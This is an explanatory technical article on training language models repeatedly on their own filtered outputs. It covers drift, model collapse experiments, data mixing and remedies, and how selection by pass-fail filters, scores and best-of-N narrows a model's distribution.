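# Self-training on a model's own filtered outputs, and how repeated rounds concentrate its distribution

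## The training loop and the terms it needs

Self-training is a way to improve a model by training it on its own outputs. In the usual form for language models, the model answers a set of prompts, a rule discards some of the answers, and the model trains on the rest as if people had written them. Developers can repeat this cycle. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a ByteDance model that handles text and images, describes four such rounds with steady gains. Each round simply trains the model to imitate a dataset, but repeated rounds can cause concentration, in which a model that spread its probability over many answers comes to give the same few nearly every time.

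Self-training is older than language models. *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) traces it to Scudder in 1965 and McLachlan in 1975. A classifier learned from a few labelled examples, guessed labels for unlabelled ones, and retrained on the guesses it scored highly. Such guesses are called pseudo-labels. Selection matters because a classifier that accepts all its guesses at once performs exactly as before, as *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) points out. Around 2017, game-playing programs such as AlphaZero used a related cycle called expert iteration, in which a search through possible moves improved on the network's first choice and the network then learned to imitate the search. From 2022, researchers applied the cycle to reasoning in language models. The model writes out its steps, and only solutions that reach the right answer go into the training set.

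### A model as a distribution over outputs

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of an output's tokens gives the probability of the whole output, so for each prompt x the model defines a distribution p(y | x) over all possible outputs y. The base model, before any self-training, has the distribution p_0.

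Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model to lower its log-loss, the average of −ln p(y | x) over those examples. If the examples follow some distribution q, the log-loss is lowest when p equals q, so training pulls the model toward the distribution its data came from. The loss doesn't directly reward truth or confidence. It does penalize omissions, even though repeated self-training ends in a handful of outputs. Each time an output appears in the data, it adds 4.6 to the total loss if the model gives it probability 0.01, and 9.2 if the model gives it 0.0001. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) uses log-loss on reference documents to measure diversity, because a model can score well only if it leaves out little of the reference text.

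### Generate, filter, train

One round has three steps. The model generates outputs for a set of prompts. A filter decides which of them enter the training set, or how much weight each one gets. The model then trains on the result by log-loss. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, put the first two steps into one formula. With p_t for the model's distribution in round t and w(x, y) for the weight that the filter gives to an output, the training data follow

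q_t(y | x) ∝ p_t(y | x) · w(x, y),

where ∝ means "proportional to", and training brings the next model, p_{t+1}, as close to q_t as it can. A pass-or-fail filter has weights of 1 and 0. Weights of exp(r/β), with r a score and β a positive constant, give the target of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the current model. So imitation of filtered data and direct pursuit of a reward are closer relatives than their names suggest.

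The repetition matters because p_{t+1} supplies the data for the next round. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) use this to distinguish the loop from methods that generate and filter data once from a fixed model. The quality of that fixed dataset limits what such methods can achieve, whereas the loop's data change with the model.

The recipe leaves many choices open, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the literature documents many of the practical details poorly. The largest open choice is who or what does the filtering. An external check is a filter that brings in information from outside the model, such as an answer key, a set of unit tests or a proof checker. A self-reward is a score that comes from the model alone, such as the probability it gives to an output or the agreement among its samples.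 *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds both kinds in use, along with filters based on written safety principles, and warns that a model that judges its own outputs may amplify its own biases. Developers often combine filters. For Seed1.5-VL, they used verifiers of correctness along with hand-written patterns that removed endless repetition and overlong reasoning. A filter both selects outputs and shrinks the dataset, and the experiments in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) can separate these effects by comparing three arms: out of 50,000 generated passages, one keeps the best-scoring 70%, another a random 70%, and a third everything.

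Training can then restart from the base model or continue from the last one. In *Break Step* (2026), each generation starts from a fresh copy of the base weights, so any concentration can pass from one generation to the next only through the text. When training continues from the last model, changes in the weights also accumulate, including changes that any further training would have caused. To isolate the effect of the model's own text, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) follows a second line of models that has the same training budget but gets fresh human text at every generation.

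The third choice is whether to keep older or human data in the mix. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) models the training data of round t as a blend of human and model-made text, where λ_t is the weight on model-made text and can change each round. At λ_t = 1 the model trains only on its own outputs, and this is the setting in which researchers worry most about model collapse (the loss of rare outputs, and later of quality). *V-STaR* (2024) describes one well-known recipe that trains each round only on that round's correct solutions, and another that adds correct solutions to the original dataset. *EvolveSearch* (2025), which builds a search agent, trains the base model on outputs pooled from the current and earlier rounds.

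The mix of self-generated and reference answers in the training data can determine whether a model's distribution narrows or widens. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) ran a five-round training loop on a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, and measured how spread out its next-token choices were on the answers it generated. When the model trained only on its own answers, the spread shrank by about a fifth per round. When reference answers replaced half of them, the spread grew by almost a third.

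### Ten questions, three answers each

A small example is enough to explain most of the remaining terms. It has ten questions with three possible answers each, and a model that gives the first answer probability 0.5, the second 0.3 and the third 0.2 on every question. The first answer is right on five of the questions, the second on three and the third on two. Because the model's probabilities are the same on every question, they don't show which questions have which right answer.

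This model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Answers it gives with 50%, 30% and 20% confidence are right 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Training with log-loss tends to produce calibration, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation. If a model were 70% confident on some class of questions but right on only 60% of them, slightly lowering the probability of its top answers would reduce the loss, and training should find such an easy correction. In tests on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, but chat models and base models that first reasoned step by step were not.

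The mode is the most probable output, here the first answer, with probability 0.5. A model that always gives the mode is right on 50% of the questions. A model that draws one answer at random from its distribution is right on only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 38%. The tail is the set of outputs with low probability. With only three answers there is barely a tail, but in a real model a thousand texts with probability 0.0001 each together make up a tenth of the total probability.

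Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), measures how spread out a distribution is, in units called nats. It is 1.03 for probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, slightly less than the 1.10 for three equally likely answers, and zero when one answer has all the probability. KL divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)), measures how far a distribution q has moved from another distribution p. Moving from the example's distribution to one that always gives the first answer yields a KL divergence of ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats. The log-loss of model p on data from q equals H(q) + KL(q‖p). The model does not affect H(q), and KL(q‖p) is zero only when p matches q.

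In the example, the model's entropy and its log-loss on the right answers both equal 1.03. Cao and colleagues hold that a model's entropy over its own texts should also match its log-loss on human text, but they find that in long outputs from base models, entropy per token rises as the text goes on, while log-loss on human text stays about level. Users therefore trim the distribution before sampling, which improves the text but reduces its variety.

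Temperature and top-p truncation are two common ways to adjust a model's next-token probabilities during sampling. Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Top-p truncation, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the others and rescales. Applied to the original probabilities, p = 0.75 removes the third answer and raises the first two to 0.625 and 0.375. Both methods act on one token at a time, so for outputs longer than one token they are not the same as reshaping the distribution over whole outputs.

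Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If one sample solves a problem with probability s, then k samples solve it with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k. In the example, two samples per question give 75% on the five questions where the first answer is right, 51% on the next three and 36% on the last two, which averages to 60%. Using a measured success rate for s underestimates pass@k on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) therefore uses 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where n is the number of samples drawn, c is the number of correct ones, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

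Three versions of the model show how these measures pull apart.

| Probabilities of the three answers | One sample right | Pass@10 | Entropy (nats) | Log-loss on the right answers (nats) | Confidence in the top answer, against how often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (the original) | 38% | 97% | 1.03 | 1.03 | 50% against 50% |
| 0.658, 0.237, 0.105 (temperature 0.5) | 42% | 91% | 0.85 | 1.09 | 66% against 50% |
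| 1, 0, 0 (always the mode) | 50% | 50% | 0 | infinite | 100% against 50% |

With each row down the table, the model does better on a single try and worse on every other measure. If a model cannot distinguish the ten questions, training it on the right answers with log loss would return it to the top row.

### Why imitation alone should change nothing

Why, then, would log-loss training on the model's own answers push it down the table? On paper it should not. Suppose the data are exact samples from the model's current distribution. The gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, is then on average

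E[∇ ln p(y)] = Σ p(y) · ∇p(y)/p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Training on a sampled output raises its probability and lowers that of the others. These changes cancel on average because the probabilities must add up to 1, but they may not cancel in a finite sample. For instance, ten draws from the example's distribution miss the third answer 11% of the time. Such random losses favour no particular output, but sampling cannot bring back an output whose probability has dropped to zero.

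Sumit and colleagues examine why the zero-gradient argument fails in practice. Their loop has no filter in the ordinary sense. In each round, the model answers 3,000 trivia questions once each, sampling with top-p at 0.95, then trains on those answers in two passes. The trained model starts the next round. Over four rounds, the average entropy per token on the model's own answers fell by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. Truncation explains part of the drop. When the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.95, top-p excludes every other token. This happened at 73% of steps at the start and 90% after five rounds, so truncation became more severe as the model became more concentrated. The second pass over each answer lowered entropy more than truncation did, because it pulls the model toward the one answer it happened to sample. The benefit of a single pass did not come only from less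 training, since a control that saw half of the answers twice, for the same number of training steps, lost more entropy than one pass over all of them. When exact sampling was combined with a single pass, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 in the last. That result comes from a single run on one small model, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effects.

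An ordinary filter is designed to break the cancellation. If it keeps every copy of the first answer and half the copies of the other two, the data contain the three answers in proportions of 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13, and a model that imitates the data perfectly moves down the table. This movement is called sharpening when the filter keeps a larger share of the answers the model already produced most often.

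Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask, in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, how accuracy can rise this way when the data-processing inequality implies that self-training cannot create information the model did not already hold. In the example, the step from 38% to 50% needs no new information, because the model already ranked the answers and random sampling made poor use of that ranking. But 50% is also the ceiling for any filter that sees only these probabilities. Such a filter has to treat all ten questions alike, so it can do no better than putting all the probability on the first answer. An answer key can favour the second answer on one question and the third on another. Given enough samples to catch each right answer at least once, a filter that uses the key can take the model to ten out of ten, and the extra information comes from the key.

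## Unfiltered loops and the loss of rare outputs

By the zero-gradient argument, training a model on exact, unfiltered samples from its own distribution favours no output on average. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that with infinitely many samples, each round would leave the parameters unchanged. With a finite number, the parameters take a random walk whose step size depends on the sample size. This walk concentrates the distribution even though it has no preferred direction.

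### Drift in a table of probabilities

The simplest learner is a table with one probability for each possible output. Log-loss training on n samples sets each probability to that output's share of the samples. Gilestro (2026) shows in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that repeatedly retraining the table on its own samples is identical to the Wright-Fisher model, the standard account of neutral drift in genetics, in which every generation is a random sample from the last. Small populations lose rare gene variants through this drift even when the variants do no harm. *Structural Drift* (2010) had already applied the theory of genetic drift to chains of learners that each learn from the one before.

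An output with probability p is missing from all n samples with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is 37%. The table then gives the output a probability of zero, and no later sample can contain it. An output that survives the first round may have appeared only once, so it can still be lost in later rounds. The overall chance of loss rises to about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. The output's expected probability stays at 0.001 because it becomes more common in the runs that keep it, by a factor of about six on average after ten rounds.

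Overall diversity falls much more slowly. A common measure is D = 1 − Σp², the chance that two random draws differ. Refitting the table leaves the expected value of each probability unchanged but adds a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Since the expected square of a quantity is its squared mean plus its variance,

E[Σp_{t+1}²] = Σp_t² + (1 − Σp_t²)/n, and so E[D_{t+1}] = (1 − 1/n) · D_t.

For the three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, D is 0.62. Ten rounds with ten samples each reduce it to 0.22 on average, while ten rounds with 1,000 samples each reduce it only to 0.614. Halving D takes about 0.69n rounds. A loop can therefore lose most of its rarest outputs while D hardly changes.

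Every run eventually puts all the probability on one output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the chance of ending on a given output equals its probability in the original distribution. This is because an output's expected probability never changes, and its final probability is either 0 or 1, so the chance that it ends at 1 must equal the probability it started with. In the example, the first answer is the one left in 50% of runs, the second in 30% and the third in 20%.

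Neutral drift thus concentrates a distribution, but not necessarily on its mode. If each of the ten questions drifts separately, the final model puts all its probability on one answer to each question and is right on 38% of them on average. Random draws from the original model are also right 38% of the time, while always choosing its most probable answer would give 50%. The difference between drifting and choosing the mode is greater for long texts, because even the most probable text may have such a small probability that drift would almost certainly end on another.

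Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for a Gaussian, or bell curve, which a mean and a variance describe completely. Each round estimates both from a fixed number of samples, using estimators that are correct on average, but the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value. With 101 samples per round, the typical variance falls by about 1% per round. The average variance across runs stays constant because the variance grows in a few of them. The mean also changes randomly, so the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Log-loss training adds a small systematic decline because its variance estimate is too low by a factor of 1 − 1/n on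 average, the same factor as for diversity in the table.

### Learners that do not copy exactly

Both results assume that each round fits the samples completely. Suppose instead that training moves each probability only a fraction η of the way toward its share of the samples. The added variance is then η² times as large, so each round multiplies diversity by 1 − η²/n, and an output missing from the samples keeps a fraction 1 − η of its probability. At η = 0.1, drift is a hundred times slower and no single round can eliminate an output. This helps explain how Sumit and colleagues kept entropy flat with exact sampling and a single pass, while drawing only one answer per question. A separate probability table for each question, fitted completely to that one answer, would have lost all its diversity in the first round.

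Neural networks also have their own biases. Gilestro ran several small networks through the same loop and compared them with exact drift. Two sequence generators gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than the theory predicts. An image autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them, did the opposite and favoured its most common outputs. On handwritten digits, its images went from thirty distinct clusters to one within fifteen rounds. Adding one parameter to the copying step was enough to reproduce either deviation from exact drift.

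Experiments can distinguish a bias from drift because a bias shifts the distribution in the same direction in every run, and a larger sample does not weaken it. Many of the best-known experiments on model collapse show signs of such a bias, often because the researchers generated text with methods that favour probable outputs.

### Experiments with language models

The experiment that made model collapse widely known belongs in this group. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They generated the continuations with beam search instead of random sampling. Beam search favors likely text because it keeps only the most probable partial texts at each step, in this case five.

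They measured performance by perplexity on real text, which is the exponential of the log-loss per token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real text had lowered it from 115 to 34. Training on generated text alone raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points, whereas keeping a random 10% of the original data in each generation led to only minor damage. Later generations wrote more text that the original model considered very probable, as expected from beam search, but they also wrote text that the original model would never have produced. By generation nine, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The experiment shows that errors compound, but not how much of the damage would remain with exact sampling.

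A missing tail also limits what later models can gain from more data. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) study scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its training data grow. In their theory, generated data can stop the improvement, shift the curve with each generation, or make a model unlearn skills. Their experiments on an arithmetic task and on text from Llama 2 support the theory. For example, suppose the i-th most common fact appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i², and a learner knows every fact it has seen. With n real samples, the share of facts in real data that it fails to recognize falls roughly as 1/√n. If it learns instead from a model that produces only the 100 most common facts, that share never falls below 0.6%, however many samples it sees.

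Ordinary test scores can improve even as a model begins to collapse. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on its own text for ten generations and tracked the entropy of its predictions on a fixed set of examples. After two generations, entropy had fallen from 3.48 to 2.64, yet perplexity on real text had improved from 30.9 to 23.0. By generation ten, perplexity had risen to 208 and entropy had fallen to 0.78. In a second loop with 10% real text, entropy fell faster at first but recovered to 2.21, and perplexity never exceeded 34.

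Zhang also tested whether a collapsed model can recover, using a collection of simple children's stories. A brief round of training with 0.5% real data brought perplexity to 64 for a model from generation two, but only to 124 for one from generation eight. With 10% real data and four times as many training steps, all the models returned to a perplexity between 37 and 41. Shumailov and colleagues had described the damage as irreversible, which is true of a loop that sees only its own output but much less true of one that regains access to real text.

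The outputs that disappear are not always the rarest. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, tracked seventeen features of English in five models, from GPT-2 to Pythia-2.8B, over eleven generations, including the original model. In each round, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and trained on them once, starting from the previous round's weights. In GPT-2, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled, while question marks fell by 92%, passive constructions by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. The text also looked more complex by common measures, with longer words and deeper sentence trees.

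Liu scored each feature by its structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations it requires. Across all five models, the rate of decline had a correlation of 0.54 with depth and 0.23 with how common the feature was at the start. When GPT-2 trained on fresh human text instead, the relation with depth disappeared. The general pattern is better supported than the claim in the paper's title that deep syntax dies. For GPT-2 alone, the correlation was not statistically significant, and in the largest model, clause-level features fell by only 3% on average while surface markers more than quadrupled.

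Liu's numbers make drift unlikely as the main cause of these changes, although *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) interprets the loss of diversity in language models as drift toward a single variant. GPT-2 used about 5.6 passives per 1,000 tokens, or about 4,300 in each round's training text. Random sampling would change that count by about 1.5% per round, or 5% over ten rounds. Passives tend to cluster in the same texts, which would raise the estimate, but probably not to 56%.

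The text generation settings were probably one cause. Liu lowered the temperature to 0.9, allowed only the 50 most probable tokens at each step and penalized repetition. In a shorter test of five generations, Liu sampled at temperature 1 without truncation. Surface markers then fell by about 11% instead of growing, and clause-level features fell by 26.5%. Neutral drift doesn't predict such a general decline either, so the way the network learns may also contribute.

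In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) repeatedly continued the pre-training of OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on text the models had generated. They varied the prompts and the data filtering. Plain recursive training improved neither perplexity nor performance on other tasks at any model size. They conclude that collapse is inherent in the procedure, and that reported cases of self-improvement depend on pipelines in which people add outside information. The lack of improvement fits the zero-gradient argument well, since a model's own samples give it no new information. It is weaker evidence that collapse is inevitable, because a model can fail to improve without losing its rare outputs.

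### Forecasting the loss of a rare group

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, estimate how likely such a loop is to lose a particular kind of output within a few rounds, without running the loop to the end. Each round trains a new model from scratch on 128 examples, of which a fixed number are real and the rest come from the previous model. They count the loop as failed if, after six rounds, typical examples of a rare group appear at less than half their original rate.

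They forecast the risk after six rounds by chaining together two results. The first is the exact probability that a training set will contain any given number of rare examples. The second comes from training models for a single round on sets with different numbers of rare examples and measuring what those models produce.

One test used clothing images from Fashion-MNIST as the real data, 20% of them bags and 80% T-shirts. The table compares the forecasts with the results and with a simpler forecast that assumes each model copies the proportions in its training set.

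| Real images per round, out of 128 | Runs that failed | Forecast with measured responses | Forecast with copied proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 35% | 22% |
| 72 | 9% | 11% | 4% |

The last column shows almost pure drift, which accounts for only about half of the failures. The rest come from how the network responds to its data.

The method depends on each round resembling the single rounds that Zhang and colleagues measured. They tried it on ten kinds of generator with simple two-dimensional data, and for nine the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. It was 16.4 points for DDIM, a sampler for diffusion models that removes noise without random steps. DDIM's samples strayed further from the data in every round, so measurements from one round did not describe later ones.

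They also found that counting a whole category can hide a loss inside it. In a version of the clothing experiment that added noise to the generated images, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

### Adding real data and keeping old data

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that, in a simple statistical model of language, training only on generated data always leads to collapse. When training also includes real data, the model stays near the original distribution only if the amount of generated data is limited. The amount of real data needed depends on what the loop must preserve and what causes the collapse.

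For pure drift, Gilestro derives an exact result for how much diversity survives when every round adds m fresh real samples to a much larger number of generated ones. Diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data, so one real sample per round preserves two thirds of it and ten preserve 95%. This level depends on the number of real samples, not their share of the training set. It rises smoothly with m, so there is no threshold at which a loop becomes safe.

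Preserving a particular rare output takes far more real data. An output with probability p appears among m real samples with probability of about 1 − e^(−mp), so seeing it in 63% of rounds requires m = 1/p. An output that occurs once in 10,000 samples therefore requires 10,000 real samples every round. Targeting the real data at specific topics helps. In a simulation with ten topics, using all the real data on one topic preserved about half of its rare items, while spreading the same amount over all ten preserved 7%.

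The share of real data becomes important when the learner has a bias. Suppose each round of training shifts the distribution by a distance b in the same direction, and generated data make up a share λ of the next training set. The total shift in the training data settles at λb/(1 − λ), regardless of the number of samples. That is 9b with 10% real data and b with 50%. Such a bias may be why Gilestro's image autoencoder needed about 10% real data, while 5% was enough in the pure drift model.

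A theorem by Bertrand and colleagues also gives a condition on the share of real data under which repeated retraining remains stable. As Zhang and colleagues note, the result is local, meaning it applies to models already close to the best fit to the real distribution. It therefore does not guarantee stability for a loop that starts from a poor model.

Another remedy is to keep the data from every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that collapse occurs when each round's generated data replace the earlier data, but not when they accumulate alongside the original real data. The table of probabilities shows why. Suppose the pool starts with n real samples and each round adds n samples from a table fitted to the whole pool. When the pool has grown to k batches, the newest batch is only 1/k of it, so the noise moves the probabilities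 only 1/k as far as in a loop that replaces its data, and diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/(nk²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to π²/6, or about 1.64, so an accumulating loop that runs forever loses only as much diversity as a replacing loop loses in about 1.64 rounds. With 1,000 samples per round, that is about 0.16%, while a replacing loop loses 63% in its first thousand rounds. Outputs in the pool can't disappear, because their copies stay there, but outputs that the initial real sample missed are still absent.

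This protection is weaker against a constant bias. A bias of size b in every round moves the pool by b/2, then b/3, then b/4, and the total grows very slowly but without limit. After a hundred batches it is about 4.2b, compared with 99b if each batch replaces the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested only randomly sampled data and left deterministic generation and human filtering for later work, so their result is best supported in the neutral case.

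Accumulation also makes the training set larger every round. Kazdan and colleagues examined a version that uses less compute because it trains each generation on a fixed-size sample from the growing pool. According to *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), they found gradual degradation, with results between those for replacement and full accumulation.

### How far the worry extends

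Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) object that researchers use the term for several different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already found at least four meanings in the literature: test error that grows without bound, concentration on one or a few outputs, collapse toward a uniform distribution, and the amplification of flaws from earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which the tail of the distribution begins to disappear, from late collapse, in which the distribution no longer resembles the original.

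Whether a loop has collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. An accumulating loop has not collapsed if the term means unbounded error, but it may have if the term means any lasting loss of rare outputs, because even the first finite sample leaves some out. Under a stricter definition, a loop has collapsed if a model trained partly on generated data can never match one trained on real data. Gilestro cites a proof that any constant share of generated data can stop larger training sets from closing that gap. By this definition, almost every practical use of generated data counts as collapse, including many that do no visible harm.

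Results from large-scale pre-training are mixed. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examines a single round of training on generated text. Training on text that another model had rephrased showed no sign of degradation at foreseeable scales, but training on generated textbook-style text produced patterns that resemble collapse. Rephrased text keeps much of the variety of its human source, while a model that writes a textbook from scratch has to supply the variety itself. Errors can't compound in a single round, so these results are weak evidence about long loops.

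In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry". He attributes it mostly to unfiltered loops with a single model, and says developers avoid it by using human data, a variety of teacher models, deduplication, and strong quality filters. The evidence supports him on catastrophic collapse, since the most severe results come from loops that replace all their data and add nothing from outside.

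However, his four remedies have different effects. Human data can supply new copies of rare outputs, and one teacher may still produce outputs that another has lost. Removing duplicates reduces the weight of common outputs, but neither this nor a quality filter can restore missing ones. The filter also favours the same kinds of output in every round, so the training data are no longer a neutral sample of the model's outputs.

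## What repeated selection does to a distribution

If each round draws unlimited samples and the model fits the filtered data exactly, there is no random drift. Selection alone then changes the distribution, according to the weight the filter gives each output.

### Pass or fail

Suppose a fraction s of the base model's outputs pass a binary filter. The first round removes the outputs that fail and divides the probability of each passing output by s, which gives the base model's distribution p_0 conditioned on passing. All outputs now pass, so a second round changes nothing. The KL divergence from the base model stays at ln(1/s) however many rounds follow. That is 0.69 nats if half of the base model's outputs pass and 4.6 nats if one in a hundred does.

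The relative odds of the outputs that pass the filter also stay the same. Suppose a coding problem has two correct programs, a common one with probability 0.4 and an unusual one with probability 0.1, and the model is wrong the rest of the time. After one round, both programs are twice as likely, at 0.8 and 0.2, and the ratio between them is still four to one.

Real loops can narrow further than this, so something other than the pass-or-fail rule must be responsible. *SPECTRUM* (2026) shows that narrowing can happen without a filter. A model trained for five rounds on its own raw programs, with no tests or scores to select among them. Pass@1 rose, but the variety of correct programs shrank.

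Several causes are possible. Finite samples reintroduce drift, and a filter speeds it up by discarding samples. If a tenth of 40 samples pass, only four remain, and a probability table fitted to four samples loses a quarter of its diversity in one round on average. Truncated or low-temperature sampling favours the common solution before any filtering. For one-token answers, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so odds of four to one become 16 to one after one round and 256 to one after two. Repeated passes over the same data narrowed the distribution in Sumit and colleagues' unfiltered loop, and they can do the same in a filtered one.

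Shared parameters are another possible cause. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so a method that produces most of the passing examples on easy problems can become more likely on hard ones, even though another method works just as well there. Finally, many filters that look like pass-or-fail tests contain a graded score. Favoring short, tidy or highly probable solutions ranks the correct outputs against each other, so later rounds can select among them.

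### Soft selection by a score

Graded selection often comes from people's choices. The image generator Midjourney shows users four images per request, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the ones they choose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when models repeatedly train on such choices. In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks output y_k with probability

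exp(r(y_k)) / Σ_j exp(r(y_j)),

where r is a score that represents the user's preferences. A higher score makes a choice more likely but not certain. With many candidates, the sum in the denominator is close to K times its average, so every round multiplies each probability by exp(r) and rescales:

p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y) · exp(r(y)) / E_{p_t}[exp(r)], and so p_t(y) ∝ p_0(y) · exp(t · r(y)).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback leads to the same family of distributions. It maximizes E_p[r] − β · KL(p‖p_0) over distributions p, which is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. This objective equals a constant minus β · KL(p‖p*), where p* ∝ p_0 · exp(r/β), so it is highest when p = p*. Setting β = 1/t gives the distribution the loop reaches after t rounds.

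In this idealized setting, t rounds of imitation are equivalent to maximizing the score directly with a penalty of weight 1/t, even though the model is never trained on the score or on any rejected output. Each extra round weakens the penalty, and nothing in the loop keeps it at a chosen level.

Weakening the penalty lets small differences in score determine which answer dominates. For example, three answers might start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and have scores of 0, 1 and 1.1. After one round, the second answer is the most likely, at 0.43. After five rounds, the third is slightly more likely than the second, at 0.52 to 0.47, and after fifty its probability is 0.99.

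Concentration is slower when the number of candidates, K, is small, because one round can multiply an output's probability by at most K. Suppose an output starts with probability 0.2 and scores one point more than each of the others. One round raises its probability to 0.27 if users choose between two candidates, 0.33 with four, and 0.40 with an unlimited number.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of exp(r) rises by at least an amount proportional to its variance:

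E_{p_{t+1}}[exp(r)] ≥ E_{p_t}[exp(r)] + ((K − 1)/K) · Var_{p_t}[exp(r)] / exp(r*),

where r* is the highest score within the base model's reach. Selection needs differences to work on. In the example with unlimited candidates, the average rises by 0.35 in the first round and 0.42 in the second, when good and bad outputs are closest to an even split, and by only 0.07 in the fifth. The average can't exceed exp(r*), so all the gains together are finite. The variances must therefore have a finite sum too, and they shrink to zero.

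By their convergence theorem, if the base model gives the top-scoring outputs positive probability, the loop approaches p_0 restricted to those outputs. A pass-or-fail filter that passed only the top score would produce the same distribution in one round. Outputs tied for the top score keep their original odds relative to each other, but if there are no ties, a single output takes all the probability. That output need not be the mode of the base model. In the three-answer example, it is the answer that started out least likely.

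Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500 for training, using simulated choices based on scores from a separately trained classifier. When the score was the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator was producing almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds.

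A second experiment scored each output by the classifier's confidence in its top guess, whichever class that was, so the score was not designed to favour any class. Yet the class proportions became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the filter kept favouring the same classes. Random drift is an unlikely explanation. With samples of 2,500, it would typically move a class with a 10% share by only about two percentage points in ten rounds, and repeat runs gave similar curves.

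### Keeping the best of N

Many pipelines don't choose at random. They draw N outputs and keep the one with the highest score, which makes repeated selection much stronger.

When scores are continuous, let u be the probability that a random output from the base model scores no higher than a given output. The best of N outputs scores no higher only if all N do, which has probability u^N. A model that imitates these winners starts the next round with u^N in place of u, so another best-of-N selection gives u^(N²). After t rounds the probability is u^(N^t), exactly the same as for a single selection of the best of N^t outputs from the base model.

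*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses this equivalence to train language models. Choosing the best of 1,024 outputs in a single round takes 1,024 samples per training example. Five rounds with N = 4 give the same result with only four samples per example in each round, but the model has to be trained five times. The table tracks such a loop, where M is the number of outputs in the equivalent single choice and the KL divergence is ln M − (M − 1)/M.

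| Rounds with N = 4 | Equivalent single choice (M) | KL divergence from the base (nats) | Chance of beating a base output | Equivalent KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1/3 |
| 2 | best of 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1/15 |
| 3 | best of 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 1/63 |
| 4 | best of 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% | 1/255 |
| 5 | best of 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% | 1/1,023 |

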